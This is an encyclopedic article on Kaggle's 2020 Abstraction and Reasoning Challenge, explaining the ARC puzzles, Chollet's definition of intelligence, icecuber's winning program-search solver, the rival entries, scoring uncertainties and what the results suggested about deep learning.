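# Kaggle's 2020 Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge

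## The puzzles, Chollet's argument and the rules of the contest

The Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge was a contest that ran from February to May 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants wrote programs to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the Keras deep learning library, had published in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as icecuber, won by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. His program searched through combinations of hand-written operations and used no machine learning.

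Researchers still cite the contest mainly because no deep learning entry scored above 1%, even though deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, dominated AI research by 2020. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) recalled this in *ARC Prize 2024* and took the failure as a sign that such networks cannot cope with tasks unlike those in their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, counted the contest as the first formal ARC competition and wrote that the winning approach defined the dominant style of solver for the next three years. Newer papers call the corpus ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors.

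### What a task looks like

A single ARC puzzle is a task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very small one, in which each number stands for a colour:

```
                   input    output

demonstration 1    1 0      1 1
                   0 0      1 1

demonstration 2    0 0      4 4
                   4 0      4 4

demonstration 3    0 0      6 6
                   6 0      6 6

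test               0 0      ?
                   0 8
```

The rule is to fill the grid with the one colour that is not 0, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. The first demonstration pair alone would also fit the rule "paint everything 1", but the second pair rules it out. Most tasks are larger. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the public training set with 9-by-9 grids, in which every red cell gains yellow neighbours on its diagonals and every blue cell gains orange neighbours above, below and to each side. Other tasks require the solver to complete a symmetrical pattern, slide a red object until it touches a blue one, or pick out the shape that occurs most often. The ARC Prize Foundation estimates that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC task.

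Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. A task typically has three demonstration pairs and one test input, though a few have two or three test inputs. The solver has to work out the output's height and width as well as its contents, and gets credit only if every cell is right. A grid of 9 by 10 cells, close to the median size, can be filled in 10 to the power of 90 ways, so random guessing is hopeless. The variable sizes also caused trouble because many machine learning methods expect inputs and outputs of fixed dimensions, as participants who described their entry for the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, pointed out.

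The corpus holds 1,000 tasks. Chollet published 400 as a training set and another 400, generally harder, as an evaluation set on which developers could check their own programs. He kept the remaining 200 secret.

### Why the tasks had to be new

The secrecy follows from an argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which objected to the habit of judging AI systems by their skill at a particular task, such as a board game. Skill depends on what a system starts with and how much practice it gets. A developer with enough data, or enough knowledge to write into the program by hand, can therefore bring a system to almost any level of skill, and the resulting score reveals little about how the system would handle something unfamiliar. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer some general ability, because the player must have learned the game. They can't infer the same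 from a chess program's skill, because its programmers may have done all the learning.

Ordinary intelligence tests have the same weakness when machines take them. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. A developer who knows the puzzles in advance can work out how to solve them and code the method. Chollet argued that in that case the developer, rather than the machine, has solved the test.

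He proposed instead to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill, over a given range of tasks, with less built-in knowledge (its "priors") and less experience. Chollet gave this definition a mathematical form, but ARC scoring doesn't use it; a score is the fraction of tasks solved. He tried to control experience and priors through the design, by giving only a few demonstrations per task and listing the priors he assumed. He conceded that he had no measure of how much generalization the hidden tasks demand.

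Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and Chollet graded it by how much they differ. Local generalization covers new examples of a known task, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new photographs of them. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, as with a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, one of his examples. He wrote that machine learning research had focused on local generalization since the 1950s, and he aimed ARC at the broad kind.

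A task can be new to a program but familiar to the program's developer. The usual measure of generalization in machine learning is performance on data outside the training set, regardless of what the developer knew. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, requires success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. A public contest can enforce this only with hidden tasks. The standard is also a reason to write tasks by hand, as Chollet mostly did. If a single program had generated them all, an entrant could have reverse-engineered that program and solved the whole set.

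Keeping the test tasks secret did not stop developers from preparing for them. Entrants could study 800 public tasks, and Chollet admitted that many tasks might overlap in their concepts, so a developer could build in operations that looked likely to recur in the hidden set.

Some built-in knowledge is legitimate on any view, because people bring it to the puzzles too. Chollet drew his list from the theory of Core Knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that human thinking rests on a few basic systems that appear early in childhood. For ARC the relevant notions are:

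- objects, which hold together, persist when something covers them and affect one another on contact;
- goals, since many output grids look like the end of a purposeful process;
- numbers up to about ten, with counting, comparison and simple addition and subtraction;
- elementary geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation, containment and connecting lines.

ARC tasks involve no language or facts about the world. Chollet thought that a solver might manage without the notion of goals, and he left open whether he had captured innate human knowledge correctly. Such a list is also much easier to state than to program. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, observed that even recognizing an "object" in an ARC grid can depend on context. Touching cells of one colour may form a single object in one task and several in another.

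### What Chollet expected

Before the contest, Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning, because each task has few examples and the evaluation tasks are not in the training set. He recommended that researchers treat ARC as a program synthesis problem, which means automatically searching for a program that fits given examples of input and output, such as ARC's demonstration pairs.

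Chollet also sketched a solver. Its developer would first write a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations made for one kind of problem, that expresses the Core Knowledge notions in a form that can be freely combined. For the toy task above, two operations would be enough: "find the colour that is not 0" and "fill the grid with a colour". Given a task, the solver would generate candidate programs from the DSL, reusing fragments that had worked on other tasks, and keep those that turn every demonstration input into its output. It would then rank these programs, perhaps by simplicity or by a likelihood learned from earlier solutions, and submit the outputs of the best three. He did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to be reliably the right one.

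The number of candidate programs is an obvious difficulty, because 100 operations give 100 million possible chains of length four, and each further step multiplies the total by 100. Brute-force program search tries combinations in bulk, which limits it to short programs. The solver in Chollet's sketch would avoid some of this search by learning from one task to the next.

Chollet thought that a human-level ARC solver would let people program machines from a handful of demonstrations across a wide range of tasks, but he called this claim highly speculative. ARC might also have what he called "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts". It had only 1,000 tasks, and a trick might solve many of them without the ability he wanted to measure. He therefore planned public competitions on the hidden tasks to recruit people to look for such tricks, reasoning that "if a shortcut exists,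 it should arise quickly in a competition setting". The contest was thus partly a test of ARC itself, and a good score from a crude method would be evidence about the puzzles as well as the program.

In launch week, Chollet wrote on Twitter that he believed a capable and motivated person could, within a few weeks, develop an approach that solved roughly 5–10% of the hidden tasks. His posts were collected by the technology blog TechTalks (2020). He did not expect anyone to solve ARC fully within ten years, but he said he knew "for a fact" that program synthesis could make partial headway. Wind scored about twice the 10% at the top of Chollet's estimate, using the general approach Chollet had pointed to.

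### The rules

Ben Hamner, Kaggle's chief technology officer, announced the launch on 13 February 2020 and called it the site's toughest competition in a long time. Final submissions were due on 27 May, and the prizes totalled $20,000. More than 190 teams had joined within days, according to TechTalks, and the ARC Prize Foundation puts the final number at 913.

Entrants submitted code, which Kaggle ran on its own machines against tasks the entrants could not see. These tasks were 100 of Chollet's 200 secret tasks, and they formed the hidden test set, which later papers call the private evaluation set. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) confirms that all four major contests on the original corpus, from 2020 to 2024, used the same 100 tasks to score entries. The other 100 were first used in mid-2024, to test commercial models over the internet. Some papers wrongly say that the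 2020 contest had 600 hidden tasks, probably because Chollet described a 600-task evaluation set in 2019, although 400 of those tasks were public. Some papers also date the contest to 2019, the year the corpus came out, and the abstract of *The ConceptARC Benchmark* gives 2021, although the body of the paper gives the correct year.

An entry could submit three answers for each test input, and only one had to be correct. Chollet chose three to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and for small mistakes in filling in a grid. The rule also let a program search submit guesses from three different candidate programs. The 2024 contest allowed only two attempts, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2020.

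Sources differ on how tasks with several test inputs were scored. Moskvichev and colleagues write that a task counted as solved only if the program solved all of them. But the chart of record scores in *ARC Prize 2024* begins at 20.6%, which would be impossible if the score were the number of whole tasks solved out of 100. Kaggle's leaderboard probably averaged over test inputs, and the hidden set would have had slightly more than 100 of these. The difference changes the winner's score by less than a percentage point, and it explains why some papers report 20% and others 21%.

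Computing power was modest. Larchenko, a member of the third-place team, mentions in his published code, *abstract_reasoning*, that he had four processor threads on Kaggle and 24 on the machine he used for his own experiments. The limits that later reports describe in detail (12 hours of running time on a single graphics card, with no internet access) applied to the 2024 contest.

### How well people do

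Nobody had published a human score on the hidden tasks when the contest took place. In 2019 Chollet reported only that each task in the corpus had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, working separately, and he asserted that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice. The baseline that researchers now quote seems to have first appeared in the original release of *ARC Prize 2024* in December 2024, more than four years after the contest closed. Two people had attempted the hidden tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

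Those scores show that the hidden tasks can be solved. They are weak evidence about the average person, because they come from only two people, whom the report doesn't describe further, and *ARC-AGI-2* later acknowledged that the benchmark had no official human baseline from consistent conditions. Studies of crowd workers on the public tasks give lower numbers. Mitchell (2024), in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, cited an experiment at New York University in which about 84% of participants, on average, solved each of forty training tasks, and she warned that this probably overstates performance on the harder sets. H-ARC, a larger study with 1,729 crowd workers, supported her warning, finding an average of 64% on the public evaluation tasks. That is still about three times the winning score of 2020, though the public tasks later proved somewhat easier than the hidden ones.

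## How the winning program worked

Wind released his program as C++ source code and explained it in a post on Kaggle's forum. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) draws on both to describe the program in detail. For each task, the program applies chains of up to four hand-written operations to the input grids and checks whether any result matches the demonstration outputs. If none does, it tries to assemble the outputs from several partial results. The design resembles the solver Chollet sketched in 2019, except that the program does not use what it finds on one task to help solve the next.

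### From input grids to pieces

Before searching, the program normalises the task's colours by relabelling them in a standard way. Two tasks that differ only in whether the shapes are red or green then become identical, so the same operation can work on both. A separate module estimates the size of the output grid, and the demonstrations are often enough to determine it. If every output is the same size as its input, for example, the test output probably is too.

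The search uses a DSL of 42 functions. Some come in several variants, such as the function that erases a colour, which has one for each of the ten colours. Counting every variant separately gives 142 operations. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted a number of Wind's functions for a solver of their own, and their list gives an idea of the vocabulary. Among other things, these functions can:

- keep only the cells of one colour, or delete them;
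- extract the space inside a closed shape;
- draw a border around each shape;
- connect shapes of the same colour with horizontal or vertical lines;
- give every black cell the colour of its nearest coloured neighbour;
- remove rows and columns that repeat the one before.

Wind's program applies each operation to all the inputs of a task together, including the test input. The resulting set of grids is called a piece. In a task with three demonstration pairs and one test input, every piece has four grids. The program starts with the piece made up of the unmodified inputs, applies its operations to it, then applies them to the resulting pieces, and so on to a depth of four. If the demonstration grids in a piece match the expected outputs, its test grid is a proposed answer. A simple program search, by contrast, would run one candidate at a time on the demonstrations and turn to the test input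 only after a success.

Here is an invented task, cut down to one demonstration pair and a language of two operations. The first, "inside", keeps only the space within a closed outline and gives it the outline's colour. The second, "paint 2", gives colour 2 to every cell that is not 0. Each column is one piece:

```
                 starting piece    after "inside"    then "paint 2"

demonstration    3 3 3 0           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0
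                 3 0 3 0           0 3 0 0           0 2 0 0
                 3 3 3 0           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0
                 0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0

test             0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0
                 3 3 3 3           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0
                 3 0 0 3           0 3 3 0           0 2 2 0
                 3 3 3 3           0 0 0 0           0 0 0 0
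```

If the top right grid is the correct demonstration output, then the two-step chain reproduces it, and the grid underneath is the answer to the test.

In this example, painting the outline and then taking its inside produces the same grids as doing the steps in reverse. The program can detect such duplicates because it stores the pieces themselves and not the chains that produced them. It keeps them in a directed acyclic graph, a network of points and one-way arrows in which no path leads back to where it began. Each point is a piece, and each arrow is an operation that turns one piece into another. When two chains produce identical grids, they share a point, and the program searches onward from that point only once. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee give the example of rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice, which restores the original, so the search goes no further along that branch. The invented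 language allows six chains of one or two operations. Together with the untouched inputs, these would make seven pieces, but only five are different because the two mixed chains agree and painting a second time changes nothing.

### Overlaying pieces

Now change the rule so that the output keeps the outline and fills its inside with colour 2:

```
demonstration output    test output

3 3 3 0                 0 0 0 0
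3 2 3 0                 3 3 3 3
3 3 3 0                 3 2 2 3
0 0 0 0                 3 3 3 3
```

None of the five pieces matches the demonstration output, so the greedy stacker selects the piece that differs from it in the fewest cells. This is the starting piece, which is wrong only in the centre cell, while every other piece is wrong in at least eight. The stacker then finds that the two-step piece from the first task supplies the missing cell. It lays one piece over the other, treating 0 as transparent, and every cell is right. Overlaying the two pieces' test grids in the same way gives the test output.

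The stacker is greedy, meaning it takes the best available piece at each step and does not undo that choice. It uses only a random subset of the demonstrations, so a finished stack may not fit all of them.

If several candidates remain at the end, the program ranks them by a measure of complexity, simplest first, and submits the top three. Simpler candidates rank higher because, among millions of pieces, some long chains will reproduce two or three small grids by accident.

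### Keeping the search small

The 142 operations can form about 407 million chains of exactly four (142⁴). The graph held at most about 10 million pieces, roughly one for every forty chains. Merging duplicates probably explains much of the difference, because many operations do nothing on a given task. For example, erasing colour 7 from grids that contain no 7 leaves the piece unchanged. Merging duplicates early saves the most work, because a chain of two operations that leads to nothing new would otherwise be extended into about 20,000 chains of four.

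The remaining work was still heavy, since ten million pieces of four grids each make 40 million grids for a single task. According to *Formal Fields* (2020), a paper on automatic code generation that used ARC as a test case, Wind mentioned spending time optimising the search code to run on several processor cores. *MADIL* (2025), which proposes a different kind of ARC solver, notes that developers of later solvers like Wind's also often limit the depth to three or four.

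Some tasks far exceed that limit. *A Divide, Align & Conquer Strategy For Program Synthesis* (Witt, Dumančić and colleagues, 2023) describes one that requires eight colour swaps. A language with one operation per swap would need a chain of eight operations, and 142 operations can form more than 10^17 such chains. The paper's solver, BEN, avoids the long chain by splitting the grid into objects and searching for a short program for each.

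The search was feasible only because every operation takes a single input. With a two-input operation, such as "lay A over B", the search would have to try pairs of pieces. The roughly 20,000 chains of length two would give about 400 million ordered pairs if all their results were different, and 10 million pieces would give 100 trillion. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee conclude that a language that could combine grids this way could be searched only to a much smaller depth.

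The stacker partly compensates for this restriction, and it needs little computation because it combines pieces only after the search has finished. To add a layer, it compares each piece with the cells that are still missing, which takes about 10 million comparisons instead of 100 trillion. Unlike the main search, Wind's stacker also uses the output grids as a guide, choosing pieces by which output cells they match. *MADIL* notes that solvers of this type generally use the output grids only to score finished candidates, which makes the search "kind of blind".

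Stacking can't entirely replace two-input operations. An overlay is always the last step, so the program can't combine two pieces and then rotate the result. A poor first layer can also rule out the right combination. Some of the functions that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted do combine grids in the middle of a chain, but they work on lists of grids, such as the objects another function cut out of a single grid.

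### Where the human knowledge entered

The program could only combine operations that Wind had written into its DSL, so the tasks it could solve depended on his choice of operations. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) reports that he built the DSL after solving 200 ARC tasks by hand. *Formal Fields* adds that he also tried to guess which ideas the hidden tasks would contain and included those in the language. The program had about 10,000 lines of code, according to *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023).

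Witt and colleagues found that some of the functions were useful for only one or a few tasks. One simulates gravity, so that shapes fall to the bottom of the grid and rest on one another. Another finds the shortest path between two points. A third, cutPickMax, merges two simpler steps by cutting a grid into parts and picking the part that ranks highest on some measure. Wind presumably merged them so that they would use one of the four available steps instead of two.

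To find out how much such functions contributed, Witt and colleagues ran the program on the 400 public training tasks, at depth four and with two minutes per task. It solved 186 of them (47%) and generated about 1.3 million candidates per task. They then removed the 12 of its 42 functions that had no counterpart in BEN, which has only 11 generic transformations but handles the division into objects separately. The program's score fell below 25%, close to BEN's 22.5%. They concluded that its performance came largely from hand-made functions and not from better search.

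The size of the drop supports the researchers' argument. The experiment somewhat favours BEN, because BEN's design determined which functions were kept, and Wind had probably studied many of these tasks while writing the functions the researchers removed. But that second point is also the researchers' argument, and it is an example of Chollet's objection that the developer, rather than the program, may have done the solving.

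### Fitting the demonstrations and getting the test right

A program can fit every demonstration and still fail the test, which is called overfitting. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* describes two typical causes, both of which affected its own solver. Either the test grid contains several objects where each demonstration had one, or the demonstrations happen to share a regularity that is not part of the rule.

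Xu and colleagues measured this problem by comparing Wind's program with their own solver, ARGA. ARGA converts a grid into a graph whose nodes are objects, then searches for rules about those objects. It uses the demonstrations to narrow the search. For instance, if no object moves in any of them, it discards all operations that move objects. In one of their sample tasks, the solver must turn grey objects of six cells red and all other grey objects blue. In another, red columns move up until they hit a blue object, and in a third, single cells grow into lines that reach a green object. Wind's program failed on two of these three tasks.

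The comparison covered 160 ARC tasks in which objects move, change colour or gain new parts ("augmentation"). *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Lei, Lipovetzky and Ehinger, 2024) later tested another object-based solver, GPAR, on the same tasks. In the table, "fitted" is the number of tasks on which a solver got every demonstration right, and "test" is the number on which it got the test right.

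| Tasks | Wind: fitted | Wind: test | ARGA: fitted | ARGA: test | GPAR: fitted | GPAR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement (31) | 21 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Recolouring (62) | 23 | 28 | 25 | 23 | 41 | 39 |
| Augmentation (67) | 35 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 23 |
| All (160) | 79 | 64 | 63 | 57 | 86 | 81 |

Wind's program got seven more tests right than ARGA but searched far more widely. It added about 2.25 million pieces to its graph for each task it solved, 300 times ARGA's average of about 7,500. It still took only 77 seconds per solved task, compared with ARGA's 179, partly because Xu and colleagues wrote ARGA in Python, which runs much more slowly than the C++ Wind used.

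Wind's program fitted 56 movement and augmentation tasks but got at most 36 of those right on the test, so it lost at least 20 to overfitting. That is more than the 15 suggested by its overall totals of 79 fitted and 64 correct. By the same calculation, ARGA lost at least six and GPAR at least five. A search through millions of pixel-level results has many more chances to find an accidental fit than a search through a few thousand rules about objects.

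On recolouring tasks the difference is reversed, with 28 correct tests and only 23 complete fits. At least five correct answers must therefore have come from candidates that failed on some demonstration. The greedy stacker could produce such answers, because it submits its closest approximation even when a few cells are wrong. Suppose the second invented task had another demonstration, in which the outline had a one-cell gap but the correct output still filled the outline. "Inside" would find no enclosed space there, so the overlay would get that demonstration wrong, but it would still solve the test, where the outline is closed. The surplus may depend on the settings, however, as Witt and colleagues counted 23 recolouring tasks as solved when they ran the program on the same set.

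The conditions also differed from those of the contest. Xu and colleagues lifted the time limit, which probably mattered little, because Witt and colleagues counted 66 of the 160 tasks as solved with two minutes per task. Counting only the program's first guess matters more than the time limit. Kaggle allowed three guesses, and the top-ranked candidate may fit the examples by accident.

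## What the other entries did and what the scores measured

Wind's closest rivals also wrote operations by hand and had a program search through combinations of them. One entrant's retrospective, *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, noted that the leading teams had independently arrived at much the same operations. Their programs cut out parts of a grid by colour, shape or position, recoloured them, checked for symmetry, and moved or copied objects. Alejandro de Miquel and two teammates took second place. Their program solved 19 hidden tasks, two fewer than Wind's, according to Simon Strandgaard's list of ARC resources, *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*.

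### From third place to 28th

Vladimir Golubev and Ilia Larchenko, who came third, also solved 19. Larchenko has published his part of their entry, which describes the contents of a grid in several ways. It can refer to a colour as "colour 7" or "the rarest colour", and to a region as "the top half" or "the largest connected block". He then wrote 32 "predictors", each for one type of task, such as connecting dots, restoring the covered part of a mosaic or pulling blocks towards one side.

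A predictor lists every rule of its type that turns the first demonstration input into its output. It repeats this for each remaining demonstration and keeps only the rules that appear on every list. If the deleted colour is 7 in the first demonstration and 4 in the second, the predictor rejects "delete colour 7" but may keep "delete the rarest colour". Larchenko could also set a predictor to skip a demonstration, in case that demonstration contained a mistake or needed a different method from the others. His part alone solved 138 of the 400 training tasks and 96 of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

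Golubev used machine learning, though not deep learning, on tasks whose output is a rectangle cut from the input. He trained a separate decision tree for each of these tasks. A decision tree is a model that makes predictions by applying a series of simple tests to the data. According to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, the tree used features computed from the grids to predict the rectangle's position, width and height. This method solved 7% of the hidden tasks.

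Cropping suits a method that has only a few examples to learn from, because there are few possible answers. A 10-by-10 grid contains only 3,025 rectangles. But because the trees could only crop, they could not help with tasks whose output was not a piece of the input. Anastasia Karpovich's program, which used brute force on cropping tasks, solved five hidden tasks, so a learned model did about as well as a search on this type of task.

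*Solving Abstract Reasoning Tasks with Grammatical Evolution* (Fischer, Jakobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a solver that searched for programs by imitating natural selection. It generated programs from the grammar of a DSL, scored them on the demonstrations, and altered and recombined the better ones to make the next generation. The DSL had four types of operation, which changed a grid, split it into layers, sorted or filtered the layers, and merged them back into a grid. If no program fitted every demonstration within the time limit, the solver skipped the task. It solved 3% of the hidden tasks and came 28th out of more than 900 teams, according to the team's account for the Lamarr Institute.

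An evolutionary search examines only some of the possible programs, so it can miss a short one that works. *Lockdown Project*, another entrant's account of a similar method, reports that the search sometimes failed to find solutions of three or four operations, even with a small set of functions. That entry solved none of the hidden tasks. Wind's program avoided the problem by trying every short chain.

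At least three teams therefore passed 10%. Strandgaard also credits an entrant called Puzzlemaster with solving 14 hidden tasks, which would make four teams if that program reached its score before the deadline. At most 27 teams passed 10%, because the team in 28th place scored 3%. The number was probably much lower, since the next-best single program on Strandgaard's list solves only eight tasks.

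### The winner's score and its margin of error

Wind reported 21 solved tasks, which fits the 20.6% in the organisers' chart if Kaggle marked each test input separately and the hidden set had 102 test inputs, the only total for which 21 correct answers give that percentage. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* show that later contests marked each test input separately, but the figure of 102 is an inference. If it is right, Wind's "21 tasks" were actually 21 test grids, and he completely solved between 19 and 21 tasks.

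A test of 100 tasks also has a wide margin of error. If the hidden tasks were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the pool that Wind's program could solve would be about 14% to 30%. Chollet did not draw his tasks at random, so the interval is only a rough guide. It is still wide enough that a lead of two tasks over second and third place is weak evidence of which program was better.

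### A leaderboard without a private half

The interval doesn't account for entrants adjusting their programs to the test, which the contest made possible. Kaggle normally divides its test data into a public part, on which entrants see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private leaderboard as a safeguard against programs that fit the public part too closely.

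The ARC contest had no private leaderboard, so entrants saw their scores on the same 100 tasks that decided the prizes. The retrospective *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* calls this the contest's one major flaw and says the organisers had been confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the tasks. Splitting the 100 tasks between public and private leaderboards would have made the scores less precise. With 10 successes on 50 tasks, for example, the confidence interval would widen to about 11–33%. But Chollet's other 100 secret tasks could have served as a private test.

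Entrants never saw the hidden tasks, but they could learn about them from their scores. If the score rose from 12 to 13 after an entrant added an operation, a hidden task probably needed it. An entrant whose score did not change had a reason to delete the operation and save running time. Entrants could also have probed the set deliberately by making the program withhold its answer whenever the output looked larger than the input. If the score then fell, the program must have been solving some tasks with larger outputs.

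Evidence from another contest suggests that such leaks need not distort a ranking much. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) reanalysed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little sign that the leaders had overfitted the public leaderboard. However, that leaderboard used 3,600 test samples, while ARC's hidden set had 100 tasks, so luck affected its scores far less. The risk for ARC also grew as later contests reused the same tasks. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them and acknowledged the danger of overfitting, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts.

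Wind followed his leaderboard score too. Barbadillo, a later ARC competitor, quotes Wind's write-up in his research notes, *State of the art*. Wind's score reached 14 after he rewrote the program to merge duplicate results. It later rose from 17 to 21 when he ran the search again with copies of each task flipped along a diagonal. The flip turns rows into columns, so an operation written for one direction can also work in the other. Wind thought this had helped more than all the optimisation needed to extend the search from three steps to four. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the four extra tasks, because flipping a grid does not depend on guessing what any particular hidden task contains.

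### Why the program did better on public tasks

Wind's familiarity with the public tasks probably had a larger effect. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran his program, it solved 209 of the 400 training tasks (52%) and 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (40%). The public evaluation score is about twice the program's score on the hidden set.

Wind had noticed that the training, evaluation and leaderboard tasks differed in character, and he decided that the evaluation set would be more useful as training material. He hand-coded solutions to 100 of its tasks and used them to improve his DSL. At the extreme, if the finished program solved all 100, it solved only 60 of the other 300, or 20%, which is almost exactly its score on the hidden tasks. If it solved 80 of the 100, it solved 27% of the rest.

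Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that most systems solve two to four times as many training tasks as evaluation tasks, while Wind's program solved only 1.3 times as many. They suggested that this was partly because he had worked on the evaluation tasks. At the usual ratio, a program that solved 209 training tasks would solve about 52 to 105 evaluation tasks, or 13–26%. Wind's hidden score falls within that range, so overfitting to the public tasks could account for most of the gap, even if the hidden tasks were no harder.

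The hidden tasks may well have been harder, though. In a 2024 comment that Barbadillo also quotes, Chollet said that solvers generally scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public evaluation tasks. He attributed this partly to overfitting and partly to the tasks themselves. He had not calibrated the two sets for difficulty, and the public one contained more easy tasks. He thought this difference arose either by chance, since there were only 100 hidden tasks, or because he wrote those tasks last. To separate the effect of overfitting from that of difficulty, someone would have to test a program on both sets whose developer had studied neither.

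### What the entries solved between them

The 2020 teams together solved far more tasks than any one team did. Chollet and colleagues later reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that 49% of the hidden tasks were solved by at least one team, and concluded that much of the set was susceptible to brute-force search.

The 49% figure in their report counts a task as solved if any team's guesses included the right answer. No entry achieved that score. One passage of the report describes it as the result of an ensemble, a program that combines the answers of several others, but an ensemble has to choose three guesses without knowing which are right. Whoever compiles the 49% figure can check every team's guesses against the solution, and with 913 teams and three guesses each, there could be as many as 2,739 for a single test grid.

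Ensembles that people later ran on the hidden tasks scored much lower. Phil Dhingra combined the first- and third-place programs and solved 29 tasks. Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* gives a score of 31% for an ensemble of the top two methods. None of the four ensembles on Strandgaard's list solves more than 31 tasks.

Dhingra's result also shows that the two programs had little overlap in the tasks they solved, even though the leading teams had chosen similar operations. Separately, the programs solved 21 and 19 tasks. If the ensemble simply reused their answers, at most 11 tasks were solved by both, and each program solved at least eight that the other missed. Wind's lead of two tasks therefore depended on which kinds of task Chollet had happened to put in the hidden set.

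Adding more programs does not necessarily help, because they must share the same three guesses. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee combined Wind's program with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and DreamCoder, a program search guided by a neural network, and tested them on the public tasks. Each grid received votes from the systems that proposed it, with more reliable systems given more weight, and the three grids with the most votes became the answer. GPT-4 and DreamCoder together solved 35 of the public evaluation tasks, but adding them to Wind's program raised its total only from 160 to 161. Either Wind's program could already solve nearly all of those 35, or the extra votes pushed out some of its correct guesses.

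The 49% is also ambiguous evidence about brute force. Most of the leading programs ran large searches, but over operations that their developers had chosen after studying the public tasks. The union therefore combines many developers' guesses about what the hidden set would contain, and they may have solved some of its tasks thanks to leaderboard feedback. The 49% does not show that one program with more computing power could have solved half the set.

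## What the result was taken to show about deep learning

Chollet and colleagues based their reading of the contest on more than the deep learning entries' scores of 1% or less. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was not an entry, but it scored 0% on the public evaluation set when given each puzzle as text and prompted directly for the answer. Wind's score of 20%, meanwhile, showed that a program of the time could solve some of the puzzles.

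Chollet and colleagues attribute the result to how neural networks are normally used. People train a network on a large set of examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, then freeze the weights and apply the network to new inputs. The researchers argue that a frozen network can only relate a new situation to situations in its training data. Because each ARC task follows its own rule, they conclude that it is "impossible for such models to apprehend entirely novel tasks".

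Chollet also made a broader claim in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), a joint talk with Knoop. He said that the failure to adapt to novelty is an intrinsic limitation "of all deep learning". In his view, networks store skills but do not create new ones, and machines that handle new problems would also need discrete program search, the family of methods that includes Wind's program. A network that succeeds by changing during the test would refute his claim about all deep learning, but not the narrower claim about frozen networks.

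Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, quotes Wind as writing, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that none of the submissions used an approach that was likely to generalize. Her source was a personal communication from Chollet, so this is not an independent second opinion. Her own review found that methods that search for programs need a lot of human-built knowledge, while deep learning needs large training sets and retraining for each new task.

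### How fair a test the contest was

Wind wrote his program's operations by hand, while a network had to learn any such operations from data, so the gap between 20% and 1% is weak evidence that search copes with novelty better than learning does. Chollet's argument rests only on the networks' low scores and some evidence that the tasks were solvable, so it doesn't depend on that comparison.

Developers can also supply human knowledge to a network through its training data. In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) generated practice puzzles by sampling operations from DSLs modeled partly on Wind's, so part of what Wind had written by hand became training material for a later neural network. They trained the network to name the operations behind a puzzle as well as to produce the output grid.

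Another objection is that three months of work on 800 public tasks, with modest computing power, cannot show what deep learning will never do. The low scores show only that no entrant had found a working method by May 2020. Chollet's supporters can answer that the tasks deliberately provide little data, since people solve them from the same few demonstrations.

Later work weakens both the excuse made for deep learning and the accusation against it. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, compared with 40% for Wind's program. Vakde trained it from scratch on the public training and evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The card was far faster than any available in 2020, but lack of data had evidently not put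 ARC beyond the reach of neural networks.

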